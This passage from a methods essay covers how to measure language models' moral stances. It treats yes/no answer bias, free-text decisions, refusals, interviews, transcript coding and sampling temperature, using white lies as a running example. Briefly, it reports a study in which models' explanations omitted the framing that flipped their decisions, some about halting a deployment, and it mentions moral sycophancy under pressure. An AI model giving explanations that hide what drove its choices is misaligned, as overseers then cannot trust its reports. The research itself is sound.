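| Always for the lie | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says "no" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A researcher who used only the first question would report that the model disapproves of white lies 70% of the time, while one who used only the second would report that it doesn't oppose them 80% of the time. Both results mainly reflect the model's preference for answering "no", which it did in 75% of all replies. A respondent who treated the two questions as opposites would say "no" exactly half the time. After correcting for this preference, the model leans slightly in favour of the lie.

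This arithmetic equates not opposing something with approving of it. A person who finds white lies neither good nor bad could honestly answer "no" to both questions and would get the same −1 as a model that says "no" regardless of the question. Huang acknowledges that yes/no answers cannot fully separate these two cases. Separating them requires further versions of the question.

### Splitting the pull into its parts

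The first step is to vary the order in which the prompt lists the two words. Let d_yf be the pull when the prompt ends "yes or no", and d_nf the pull when it ends "no or yes". Huang splits the first of these, which is what an ordinary test would measure, as follows:

position = ½(d_yf − d_nf)

word = ½(d_yf + d_nf)

If the model in the example has a pull of −0.50 with "yes or no" and −0.30 with "no or yes", the position part is −0.10 and the word part is −0.40. The model is biased toward the word "no" and slightly toward whichever word comes second. The two biases add together when "no" is second and partly cancel when it is first.

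Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had the largest overall pull in the study, at −0.91, meaning it said "yes" in only about one answer in twenty. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21. These numbers are uncertain because many of the model's replies did not contain a readable "yes" or "no", and only 43% of the planned sets of matching questions were complete.

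The direction of the position effect varied between models. In this test, Google's Gemini models leaned towards the first option, while the Claude models with sizeable effects leaned towards the last. Some models changed direction when the labels changed. Researchers therefore cannot correct for order by subtracting a standard amount.

The word part still mixes two things, since "yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with arbitrary letters. A prompt might ask, "Do you approve?" and tell the model to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no. Other versions ask, "Do you oppose?", swap the meanings of the letters, or list "B" first. These three two-way choices give eight versions. Across all eight, each letter means "yes" equally often and comes first equally often, and a consistent respondent gives as many affirmative verdicts as negative ones. Huang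 calls any surplus of affirmative verdicts "verdict attachment".

For Sonnet 4.5, verdict attachment was +0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This counts against the charitable reading of its "no" answers, that the model neither approved nor opposed. A neutral model should have kept giving negative verdicts when the letters replaced the words, but Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the letter B, at least on the 11 dilemmas with complete data.

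OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse pattern. With no reasoning, its pull in the ordinary yes/no test was −0.08, with a 95% interval that included zero, so it would have appeared to be one of the least biased models. With letters as labels, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study. It agreed with whatever the question proposed about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a consistent respondent. The result recurred when Huang used numerals or plus and minus signs as labels.

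A yes/no test cannot separate a model's tendency to use the word "yes" from its tendency to affirm, however carefully the researcher balances it, because the word and the affirmative verdict occur together in every version. If a model tends to affirm but avoids the word "yes", the two tendencies can cancel, and the test will show no effect. Using letters as answers separates the word from the verdict, but it also gives the model the extra task of translating its verdict into a code. Some of the attachment may come from that task.

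Huang's follow-up supports this caution. Instead of changing one verb, Huang rewrote the whole question, so that one version asked about an action and the other about its alternative. For white lies, the pair might be "Should you lie to your friend?" and "Should you tell your friend the truth?" Luna's attachment then fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, while a pull of −0.29 towards "no" appeared in the yes/no version. The size and even the kind of bias depended on how the researcher reversed the question, so an agreement bias of 0.42 is not a fixed property of Luna.

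### Why a small bias can mislead

The choice of dilemmas matters too. Form has most influence when a model is close to undecided, and hardly any when it leans heavily to one side. Huang describes this with a standard S-shaped curve, σ, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is the model's stance on one dilemma, as measured by separate graded ratings, m is its susceptibility to the form, and s sets how gradually its answers change as the stance changes. If a model with m = −0.2 and s = 0.2 is evenly balanced on a dilemma (θ = 0), the formula gives p+ = 0.27 and p− = 0.73, a pull of −0.46. If the same model is firmly against the act (θ = −0.8), the pull is only −0.04, even though its susceptibility is the same.

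A researcher who tests a model on murder, torture and theft could therefore find almost no form effect and wrongly conclude that form doesn't affect its answers about white lies. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, showed small pulls overall, but it was near the balance point on only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near it on 17 of the 18 and still showed little sign of a pull on word or position, which is much better evidence of robustness. White lies divide people and may well be near the balance point for many models, so that item needs its own test.

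Letting a model reason before it answers can reduce some of these effects. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's pull moved towards zero by 0.70. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the position effect but left the preference for "no". GPT-5.4-mini moved away from zero, from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high one. The name of a setting also doesn't reliably indicate how much a model reasoned. On the low setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of queries. A study should report how much the model reasoned as well as how much reasoning the researcher requested.

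### Asking for a decision in words

If the answer code causes the trouble, a researcher can leave it out. In the last part of the experiment, the models read a dilemma and its two courses of action and stated in their own words what they would do. A second model, the judge, then classified each reply as favouring one course, favouring the other, or making no clear commitment, without assessing the dilemma itself.

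Judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and disagreed only about whether a reply contained a decision. Reordering or renaming the judges' own options did not reverse any decision.

The free-text decisions also correlated strongly with the graded ratings. Huang asked each model to rate how acceptable, right or advisable each course of action was, on scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with each scale presented in both directions. The stance θ is the average rating of one course minus that of the other, after rescaling. Across dilemmas, the median correlation between θ and the free-text decisions was 0.87. The correlation between the free-text decisions and the balanced yes/no stance, z, was just as high. Because the three methods use different answer formats, their agreement is good evidence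 that most of these models had a stance on most of these dilemmas that was not an artifact of any one format.

A high correlation between two methods shows only that they put the dilemmas in a similar order. It would stay high even if one method made a model look more permissive on every dilemma. All three methods used the same stories, so their agreement doesn't show whether a model would take the same stance in a new story about the same moral issue. The dilemmas are also well known and may have been in the models' training data. The free-text task was still a forced choice of a sort, since one of its twelve prompts begins, "You must decide." The high rate of clear decisions therefore doesn't mean that the models would have taken sides if a user had simply asked what they thought.

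Free-text answers are also sensitive to wording. When Röttger and colleagues changed the instructions for their longer pieces, for instance from a blog post to a podcast, GPT-3.5 gave answers on both sides of 13 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so for 10. Researchers should still vary the prompt and have people check a sample of the judge's coding. The check matters most for distinguishing a hedged decision from no decision. Among 120 difficult replies that Huang coded by hand, the two judges agreed with the human coding on this distinction only 88% and 78% of the time. Longer interviews need more elaborate coding because one transcript may contain several positions.

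### Refusals are results

Many researchers treat replies that don't answer the question as gaps to fill. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, for example, the researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas from earlier studies of people. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, they sent a standard follow-up asking it to choose one of the options. The follow-up makes sense for their aim, which was a direct comparison with the human participants. But an immediate "no" is a different observation from a "no" given after first declining to answer, and readers need to know how many of each there were.

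Few of these replies are outright refusals. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers from their unforced test. In 95% the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, yet 63% went on to give arguments for both sides and 22% gave arguments for one side. Only 6% refused to provide any answer. Giving both sides is a good response to a contested question, and OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec instructed the company's models to do so for most moral questions. Forcing a choice discards the response that the developer intended and most users would see.

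A model asked the white-lie question 100 times might answer "No" 40 times and "Yes" 10 times, set out both sides 45 times, and decline to answer 5 times. If the researcher drops the last two groups, she can report that 80% of the answers oppose white lies. Across all runs the figure is 40%, and the most common response was to set out both sides. Both percentages are correct, but a paper that reports only the first makes the model seem much more opinionated. To learn which way the model leans, the researcher can still ask it to choose, as long as she reports the forced answers separately and gives the share of runs that needed forcing.

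Refusals can depend on settings with no obvious connection to ethics. In Huang's study, 4.3% of the main queries ended in a refusal, mostly on two dilemmas about a vet. Sonnet 4.6 refused almost all of the 480 rating questions about these two dilemmas when its reasoning was off or on low. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens it refused none of them, although it typically used only seven tokens. Its behaviour on these questions also changed between rounds of data collection. A table that left out the refusals would have hidden these differences.

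Researchers also need to check that an apparent refusal is not a failure of their own software. On the main yes/no questions, Huang's program could not read 2,400 of the 6,912 answers from Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning. All but one of them contained a clear "yes" or "no", which the model had put in bold with a full stop inside the formatting. Dropping these answers would have biased the results, because the program failed more often on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided. The remaining answers would have overrepresented dilemmas where the model leaned clearly one way.

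Other replies cannot be classified. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* reports a reply as invalid when converting it to a number would take too much interpretation. Between 0.2% and 0.8% of its human ratings were invalid, and the rate was significantly higher for base models than for models trained to follow instructions. A results table for the question about white lies should have separate rows for "Yes", "No", both sides, declined and unreadable, and should count every run in one of them.

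## Open-ended interviews and the interpretation of transcripts

A model that presents both sides of the white-lie question may still treat some lies as acceptable and others as wrong. A multiple-choice item won't show this, but a follow-up question might, such as whether the answer changes if the friend has asked for the truth or if the lie concerns her health. Qualitative researchers routinely ask people such questions, and some now ask chatbots too.

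### The case for interviewing a model

In *Interviewing AI*, Jarrahi (2025) proposes studying AI systems the way social scientists study people. The researcher starts with open exploration to learn a system's quirks, then probes more systematically by varying prompts, staging scenarios and asking "what if" questions. The researcher can follow one system over time or give several systems the same tasks. Jarrahi treats a prompt and its response as a single unit of analysis because the human and the machine produce the exchange together. He also warns against reading human intentions into the output.

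One earlier experiment is Balmer's (2023) *A Sociological Conversation with ChatGPT about AI Ethics, Affect and Reflexivity*, a dialogue with the chatbot published in the journal *Sociology*. Balmer conducted it in real time and gave it an ironic, parodic form to comment on what such programs might mean for the humanities. It would be unfair to judge the piece as a measurement of ChatGPT's values, and a mistake to cite it as one.

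In research with people, standardised questionnaires make answers comparable by fixing the wording, while conversational interviews let the interviewer probe and check an interpretation on the spot (Barari 2026). Suppose a model says that one shouldn't lie to a friend about her bad novel. When asked why, it says that she needs honest feedback to improve. When asked about a friend who is dying and will never write again, it says that a kind lie would be fine. Its rule against lying was apparently about giving useful feedback. Another model might reject the lie in both cases, although both models would answer "No" to a closed item asking whether one should lie to a friend about her bad novel.

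Models are easier to interview than people in one respect. A researcher can save a conversation at any point and continue it from there several times, each time with a different follow-up question. A person would still remember the first follow-up when answering the second.

### Do the stated reasons matter?

The reason a model gives after a verdict may be a justification invented on the spot. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this with small open models and factual questions. Each question came with several candidate answers and a short profile of each. The model chose one, then named the rival it had ruled out and what that rival's profile lacked. One model, for example, ruled out a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact to the rival's profile and asked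 again. As a control, Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

The models named a gap in a rival's profile in 20.8% of cases unprompted and in 72.5% when asked for reasons, with almost no change in accuracy. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact the model described as missing.

In the main test, when three models chose among four options, the missing fact moved the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26). Rastogi found no clear sign of this effect in three other models, or in the original three when they had six options. In the six-option test, even an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when it was added to the profile of the rival the model had named than when it was added to the profile of an option the model hadn't mentioned. Some of the movement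 therefore did not depend on the content of the reason.

Larger models also leave things that affect their decisions out of their explanations. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed the material that models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used to make decisions, including some about halting a deployment. Changing the framing of a report flipped between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions, but only 20–68% of the explanations mentioned the framing. According to the study, some of these omissions may occur because a change in prose is harder to name than a change in a number.

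An interviewer can adapt Rastogi's method. If a model says that lying to a friend is wrong because she would find out, the interviewer can ask again, in a fresh conversation, about a friend who could never find out. A control version adds an irrelevant detail of the same length, such as the colour of the friend's front door. If only the first change alters the verdict, the stated reason probably matters. If neither does, the stated reason may have had no effect, or another reason may have been sufficient alone.

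### Leading probes and selective quotation

Follow-up questions can also suggest an answer. Interviewers can avoid inviting agreement by asking "What would you tell her?" instead of "Wouldn't it be cruel to tell her?" A partial safeguard is to record the model's judgment before challenging it, as *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) does, so that readers can see what changed under pressure.

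Some researchers write leading prompts on purpose. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) catalogues human-like expressions in ChatGPT's output. Direct questions about inner states often produced disclaimers, so the team wrote 100 prompts to elicit such expressions, including some that asked the model to play a role, such as a child on Christmas morning. Role-play was especially effective at avoiding the disclaimers. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can produce, but it doesn't show what the model usually produces. A similar study of white lies would establish only that a chatbot can defend them when prompted to.

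Quotations can also make a rare answer look typical. If a model defends white lies in 5% of conversations, a researcher who holds 20 independent conversations has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one such defence. She can then quote it accurately without revealing how rare it is. Choosing examples by their outcome has legitimate uses. *Who's Asking?* (2025) analysed 2,000 question-answer pairs from cases where a description of the user had changed the accuracy of the answer, to understand how the answers differed. But such a sample cannot show how common the change is. A researcher who quotes a transcript should report how many others contain the same pattern and also quote the clearest counterexample.

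### What experienced interviewers noticed

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues had 19 qualitative researchers interview GPT-4-turbo. Each researcher wrote a system prompt describing one or more participants from a recent project of their own, and interviewed the model in that role. The interviews produced 179 questions and answers. The researchers were surprised at first by how closely the answers resembled those of real participants, but became more critical as the conversations went on.

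Critics raised six objections to interviewing language models in place of people. They said the answers lacked the concrete people, places and events of real accounts, that it was unclear whose viewpoint the answers expressed, and that the method gave the researcher too much influence over the data. They also said it removed participants' consent and agency, could erase the perspectives of whole communities, and might make qualitative research look easy to replace.

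These objections concern a model that stands in for people. The last three are much weaker when the model itself is the subject, because it isn't replacing anyone. The first means something different in that case. One interviewee complained that "you can have detail without depth", and answers averaged about 357 words. A generic answer is a poor substitute for a gig worker's story, but in a study of the model it is a finding about how the model talks.

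The other two problems apply in full. One researcher found that the model had mixed managers' views into the account of a fictitious worker, and an interview about white lies could mix viewpoints in the same way. The researchers also worried about confirmation bias, because they could keep adjusting prompts until the answers met their expectations. Small changes of wording sometimes turned a negative account into a positive one, and the model rarely challenged the premise of a question, though their human participants had. Models newer than GPT-4-turbo may object more readily, but researchers can still adjust the prompts and rerun the interview.

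### Drawing conclusions from moral prose

Neuman and colleagues' study of eight models shows both careful and less careful ways to read such answers. The researchers asked the models seven questions about their own ethics and gave them five dilemmas. They describe their subject as "expressed ethical logic" and state that their categories summarise the considerations in the text, not hidden psychological causes. They also recorded refusals to choose.

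Neuman and colleagues are similarly careful with the six stages of moral reasoning proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models placed most of their own reasoning in the top two stages. The researchers take this as evidence of how models present themselves, not of moral maturity.

Their reading of the Heinz dilemma is weaker. In the dilemma, a man steals a drug he can't afford to save his wife's life, and all eight models, when pressed, judged the theft justified. The researchers conclude that this shows a "strong consequentialist tendency", meaning that the models judge acts by their results. But by their own summary, Claude's reason was that the right to life takes priority and Perplexity's was that the motive was compassionate, and neither reason appeals to results. The researchers also describe each model's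 character, calling GPT-5 direct and Claude full of philosophical qualifications, but they leave systematic repetition of the prompts to future work, so some differences between models might be differences between runs. They don't report who coded the answers or how well the coders agreed.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge to assign Kohlberg stages to more than 600 answers from 13 models. The six dilemmas included one about a doctor telling the truth and one about a broken promise. The judge put 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people, and the results differed little between dilemmas. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without the underlying moral development. Some models also paired high-stage arguments with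 choices more typical of lower stages.

That supports Neuman and colleagues' caution about the stages. But Kasat and colleagues go too far when they treat the constant scores as proof that the models give the same response to every problem. Two arguments can belong to the same stage and have little else in common. A judge model that assigns any mention of rights or dignity to a high stage would also produce nearly constant scores. Kasat and colleagues compared three judge models, but that won't reveal a tendency all three share.

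### Two codings of one answer

To count what transcripts contain, researchers code them, which means attaching labels to passages or whole answers according to written rules. Even a short answer can support different labels. Suppose a model replies to the white-lie question as follows:

"I'd usually avoid lying, even to be kind. Friends rely on each other for an honest opinion. But if she's already had the haircut, telling her it looks nice does no harm, and I wouldn't call it wrong."

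| Passage | First coding | Second coding |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd usually avoid lying" | General rule against the lie | The speaker's own habit, with no verdict on other people |
| "Friends rely on each other" | Reason for the rule | Claim about what friends expect |
| "I wouldn't call it wrong" | Exception for harmless cases | Verdict on a typical white lie |
| Whole answer | Against, with an exception | Acceptable when harmless |

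The first coder looks for the general rule, and the second looks for a verdict on the kind of lie in question. Both readings are defensible, but two studies could report opposite stances if each used a different one. The researcher has to decide beforehand which reading her claim requires.

That decision belongs in a codebook, which defines each label, gives borderline examples and says what to do when an answer contains several positions. Jarrahi's exploratory phase is a good time to write it, as long as the researcher then applies it to new transcripts. Otherwise, she has fitted the labels to the answers she is counting. Trying out the codebook should also reveal labels that are too broad to be useful. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, a label for expected-value reasoning accounted for 92–100% of the explanations at one stage, so it couldn't distinguish patterns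 of behaviour.

Counting words is quicker than coding by hand, but longer answers contain more moral words. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) checked whether length explained its results by repeating the analysis with a classifier less sensitive to length, and found consistent patterns. *Incoherent by Design?* instead translates free text into logical statements and searches for contradictions, though someone still has to decide whether a word like "usually" permits exceptions.

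### Blind coders and measures of agreement

Coders should not know which model produced an answer or which version of the interview it came from. Otherwise, a coder who expects Claude to be strict about honesty may read a hedge as a "No". Researchers can hide the model by removing company names and phrases that identify it. Hiding the version is harder because coders often need the question to understand the answer, as Jarrahi implies by treating prompt and response as one unit. Researchers can show coders the question without telling them the hypothesis or which answers will be compared.

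Researchers' expectations can affect how they interpret even small details in a transcript. When a model began a reply about a blocked website with "I see", Karami and colleagues coded the phrase as suggesting bodily presence because it refers to vision. They describe their approach as a generous interpretation of human-like responses. Two of them coded the material independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but readers also need to know how often the coders agreed before that discussion.

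Raw agreement can be misleading because coders sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected if each coder assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two coders each label 80 of 100 answers "against" and 20 "acceptable". They agree on 70 of the "against" answers and 10 of the "acceptable" ones, so p_o is 0.80. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80. When labels are this uneven, researchers should publish the full table of agreements alongside kappa.

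Researchers should also publish every transcript. Kapania and colleagues withheld theirs to protect the researchers they had studied, but that reason rarely applies to a study of the model itself. Rastogi released every raw response and described an error that shows why publication matters. In 17.1% of the answers that could be checked, a program for reading the models' choices had returned the option the model had just rejected. Without the correction, the study would have reported six statistically significant contrasts instead of four.

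### Consistent coding can still be wrong

Using a model as the coder saves a lot of work. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) cites a study in which a model cut coding time by 81% with 80% accuracy, but notes that performance varies between contexts. A model coder can also be extremely consistent, which makes it easy to trust.

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) tested whether that trust is justified, using 348 responses to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation. The organisations and citizens who responded had both written free text and answered survey questions. A Qwen model scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainable AI. The scores were almost identical over five passes, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement between repeated scores) above 0.99,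 but they correlated with the survey answers at only 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

One likely cause was that the questions didn't match. The coding prompt was "Does the text talk about safety risks?", while the survey question was about how concerned the respondent was. An organisation might discuss safety at length because regulators expect it to. Relative to other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in their public texts than in the survey, and public authorities expressed less.

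The texts came from people and organisations, and the study used one model and one consultation. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also don't treat the survey as the truth, since wording and social pressure affect survey answers too. But researchers can easily make the same mistake with interviews. A coder can consistently record how often a chatbot mentions honesty, and the researcher can then report that count as a measure of how much the chatbot values it. A model that calls honesty important but approves every white lie would score high. To detect this, the researcher has to compare the codes with the model's verdicts on specific cases, and later with its conduct.

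### The interpretivist reply

Many qualitative researchers would reject agreement statistics. Interpretivists hold that social research should understand what words and actions mean in their setting, and that the researcher takes part in making that meaning. Friese (2026), in *Interpretivism and AI*, argues that interpretation and measurement have different goals, and objects to computational work that sets out to "measure meaning" while calling itself interpretive. Interpretivists ask researchers for reflexivity, an explicit account of how they and their tools shaped the reading, rather than an attempt to remove their bias. Kapania and colleagues declined to calculate agreement between coders because they considered coding part of their thinking and not its final product.

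This is a reasonable defence of close reading. One reader might think the haircut answer presents friendship as a duty to be candid, and another might think it presents friendship as care. Forcing them to agree on a label could lose something that is in the text. Friese's question about how computational systems leave marks on research is also useful, because a chatbot's answer is shaped by its training, its system prompt and the interviewer's words.

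Interpretation of this kind can support claims about a particular exchange, such as which ideas of friendship it drew on, how a follow-up question shifted its terms, or what a model was able to say in that setting. It can also suggest a distinction that nobody had thought to put in a questionnaire. But claims that a model "usually" gives an answer, or gives it "more than other models", are about frequency and require counting, however reflexive the researcher is. With people, an interpretivist can also appeal to what a speaker's words mean in her life. It is disputed whether a chatbot's words have any such meaning for the chatbot, so its transcript is safer to read as a document. A sociologist who has studied one transcript closely can write that ChatGPT defended the lie by describing friendship as care, but she would need many more conversations to write that ChatGPT sees friendship that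 way.

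## Temperature, repeated runs and random variation

A researcher has to ask a model about white lies more than once before writing that it "usually" defends them. The number of times needed depends on how much the model's answers vary by chance, which depends partly on settings that the researcher or the company chooses. A thousand replies to one wording show very precisely how the model responds to that wording, but they may show little about its stance on white lies.

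### What temperature does

Before each token, a model gives every candidate a score. The program turns the scores into probabilities as follows:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of candidate i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the candidates. If only two answers are in play, the probability of the favoured one depends on the gap g between their scores:

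P(favoured) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

Suppose a model scores "No" one point above "Yes" on the white-lie question. The probability of "No" is 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.99995 at 0.1, and it approaches 1 as the temperature nears 0. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so programs use greedy decoding instead.

A model whose scores stay the same would answer "Yes" in 27% of runs at temperature 1 and in 12% at temperature 0.5, so a reader can't interpret either percentage without knowing the temperature.

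Greedy decoding hides how a model's probability is split between answers. A model that gives "No" a probability of 51% produces the same greedy answer as one that gives it 99%. This can distort the total score on a questionnaire. If a model gives the strict answer a probability of 55% on each of 20 moral questions, greedy decoding returns 20 strict answers, while sampling returns about 11.

When the model reasons before it answers, greedy decoding can return the less common verdict. For example, a model might begin its reasoning by discussing trust in 40% of sampled runs, kindness in 35%, and the friend's situation in 25%. If the trust opening always leads to "No" and the other two always lead to "Yes", 60% of sampled runs will end in "Yes". Greedy decoding will still answer "No" every time because it takes the most probable opening.

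### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Commercial services don't always return the same text for the same prompt under greedy decoding, although in theory they should. Google Cloud warns in its documentation that results at low temperatures are predictable but "not completely" deterministic.

In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the total to 101 after rounding. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the program splits long sums. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last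 digits of a model's scores. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text continues from a different word.

Horace He sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When he replaced the usual routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower. Researchers can use them when they run open models on their own machines, but usually not when they use a commercial service.

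Queens is part of New York City, so the texts diverged at that point without disagreeing about the fact. Counts of distinct texts therefore overstate how often a model changes its answer. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the number of different texts at temperature 0 averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. None of these figures measures how often a verdict would change. To measure that, the researcher has to code the answers or use a format that makes them easy to compare.

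Rounding matters most for contested questions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that firmly rejects torture will probably do so on any server, but a model almost evenly split on whether white lies are acceptable might change its answer between runs, even at temperature 0.

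### Models without a temperature setting

Some current models don't let the user choose a temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had no such setting. The researchers instead ran their whole task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements, three times. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements. A questionnaire could behave similarly, with a steady average score but individual answers that change from run to run.

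Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings when they use Claude Fable 5.2. The effect of including a temperature depends on the model and the service used to reach it. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if the temperature is not the default, which a researcher is unlikely to miss. OpenRouter passes requests on to providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 can include a temperature but that it "will be ignored". A researcher could therefore report in good faith that she used temperature 0 when the setting never took effect. If she asks for the same long answer twenty times and gets twenty different texts, that suggests the setting was ignored, because so much variation would be unusual if temperature 0 were in effect.

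Reasoning is also becoming compulsory. Developers could switch it off in Claude Opus 5 except at the highest effort levels, but according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newer models reject requests to do so. This rules out designs like that of Wasson and colleagues, who switched reasoning off and read the probabilities of the first token. To estimate how often one of the newer models gives each answer, a researcher has to run the same prompt many times and count the answers.

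### Greedy and sampled answers to the World Values Survey

Libovický's experiment with World Values Survey items also tested how much the decoding method matters. He compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling at temperature 0.7. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 0.9. He also compared asking only for a score with asking for reasoning first.

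The table gives the mean squared difference between each model's answers in English and the American averages. For comparison, the gap between Americans and Iranians is 0.046.

| Model | Score only, greedy | Score only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
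| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

The Mistral model is the clearest example. With the same reasoning-first prompts, its distance from Americans was 0.022 when Libovický sampled its answers and 0.188 when he used greedy decoding. The larger distance is about four times the gap between Americans and Iranians. A paper could therefore report either that the model shares American values or that it is further from them than Iran is, depending only on a setting that many papers mention in passing or not at all.

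Greedy answers were further from the American averages in all eight comparisons. This may be partly because a single answer on a ten-point scale has to be a whole number, whereas an average over many runs can fall anywhere, and averages of varied answers tend towards the middle. Suppose a country is split on a question and averages 5.5. A model that picks numbers from 1 to 10 at random will also average about 5.5 over many runs, so its difference from the country will be close to zero. A model that always answers 8 will have a squared difference of 0.077, more than the gap between Germans and Iranians. A small difference on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a model answers as the people of that country do.

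Libovický recommends asking for reasoning first and sampling at least 100 times. His estimates of the squared difference needed about 100 samples to settle within 0.005 of their final value. He prefers this setup because it resembles the way people use chatbots and usually brings the answers closest to the survey data. The resemblance to ordinary use is the better reason, since researchers measuring how close a model is to Americans can't choose a method because it makes the model look closest. With EuroLLM, however, reasoning first moved the sampled answers further from the American averages.

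Sampling settings also affect how often each answer appears. If a model gives "No" a probability of 85% and "Yes" 15%, a temperature of 0.7 raises "No" to 92%. Programs normally apply the temperature before the nucleus cut-off, so a cut-off of 0.9 then leaves only "No" to draw from. A hundred runs would be unanimous, even though the model originally gave "Yes" a probability of 15%. Researchers who want the model's own probabilities should sample at temperature 1 with no cut-off, if the provider allows it. Those who want to know what users of a product see should use that product's settings.

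Much of the earlier literature relied on very few answers per question. Of the 25 studies in Libovický's list, three used greedy decoding and seven sampled a single answer per question. Four drew 100 samples, and five read the probabilities directly from the model. This last method avoids sampling error but works only for short answers and for models that give access to these probabilities.

### Runs are not respondents

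A hundred runs of a model can look like a survey of a hundred people, and Libovický deliberately treats them that way, citing work that describes a language model as an ensemble of many agents or as a compressed library of many people's writing.

This allowed Libovický to study how answers to different questions are related. In human surveys, for example, people who want a larger role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He computed the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for the survey and across runs for each model. He summarised the overall strength of these correlations in one number, the correlation norm, and used a second, the self-correlation distance, to measure how much two sets of correlations differ. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between countries, and from 1.17 to 2.13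 between the models and Americans when the prompts were in English.

The Mistral setup that came closest to the American averages had a correlation norm of 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans, so its answers were much more strongly correlated with one another than people's are. Its distance from the American correlation pattern was 1.62. Llama 3 with the same setup was further from the American averages, but its correlation pattern was more human, with a norm of 1.70 and a distance of 1.29. A model can therefore match a country's averages without connecting opinions the way people there do.

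But the correlations may come from the interview and not from anything that lasts beyond it. Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so it generated its later answers from text that included its earlier ones. If chance produced a pious answer early on, more pious answers would be a natural continuation. If Libovický had asked each question in a fresh conversation, nothing would link the seventh answer about religion to the seventh answer about mothers, and any remaining correlations would be due to chance. A person's answers would still be related if an interviewer asked the questions in different weeks, because the same person would be answering.

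The spread of answers also means something different for a model than for a human survey. If 27% of Danes approve of white lies, no survey setting can change how many approve, but a researcher can cut a model's "Yes" answers from 27% to 12% by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5.

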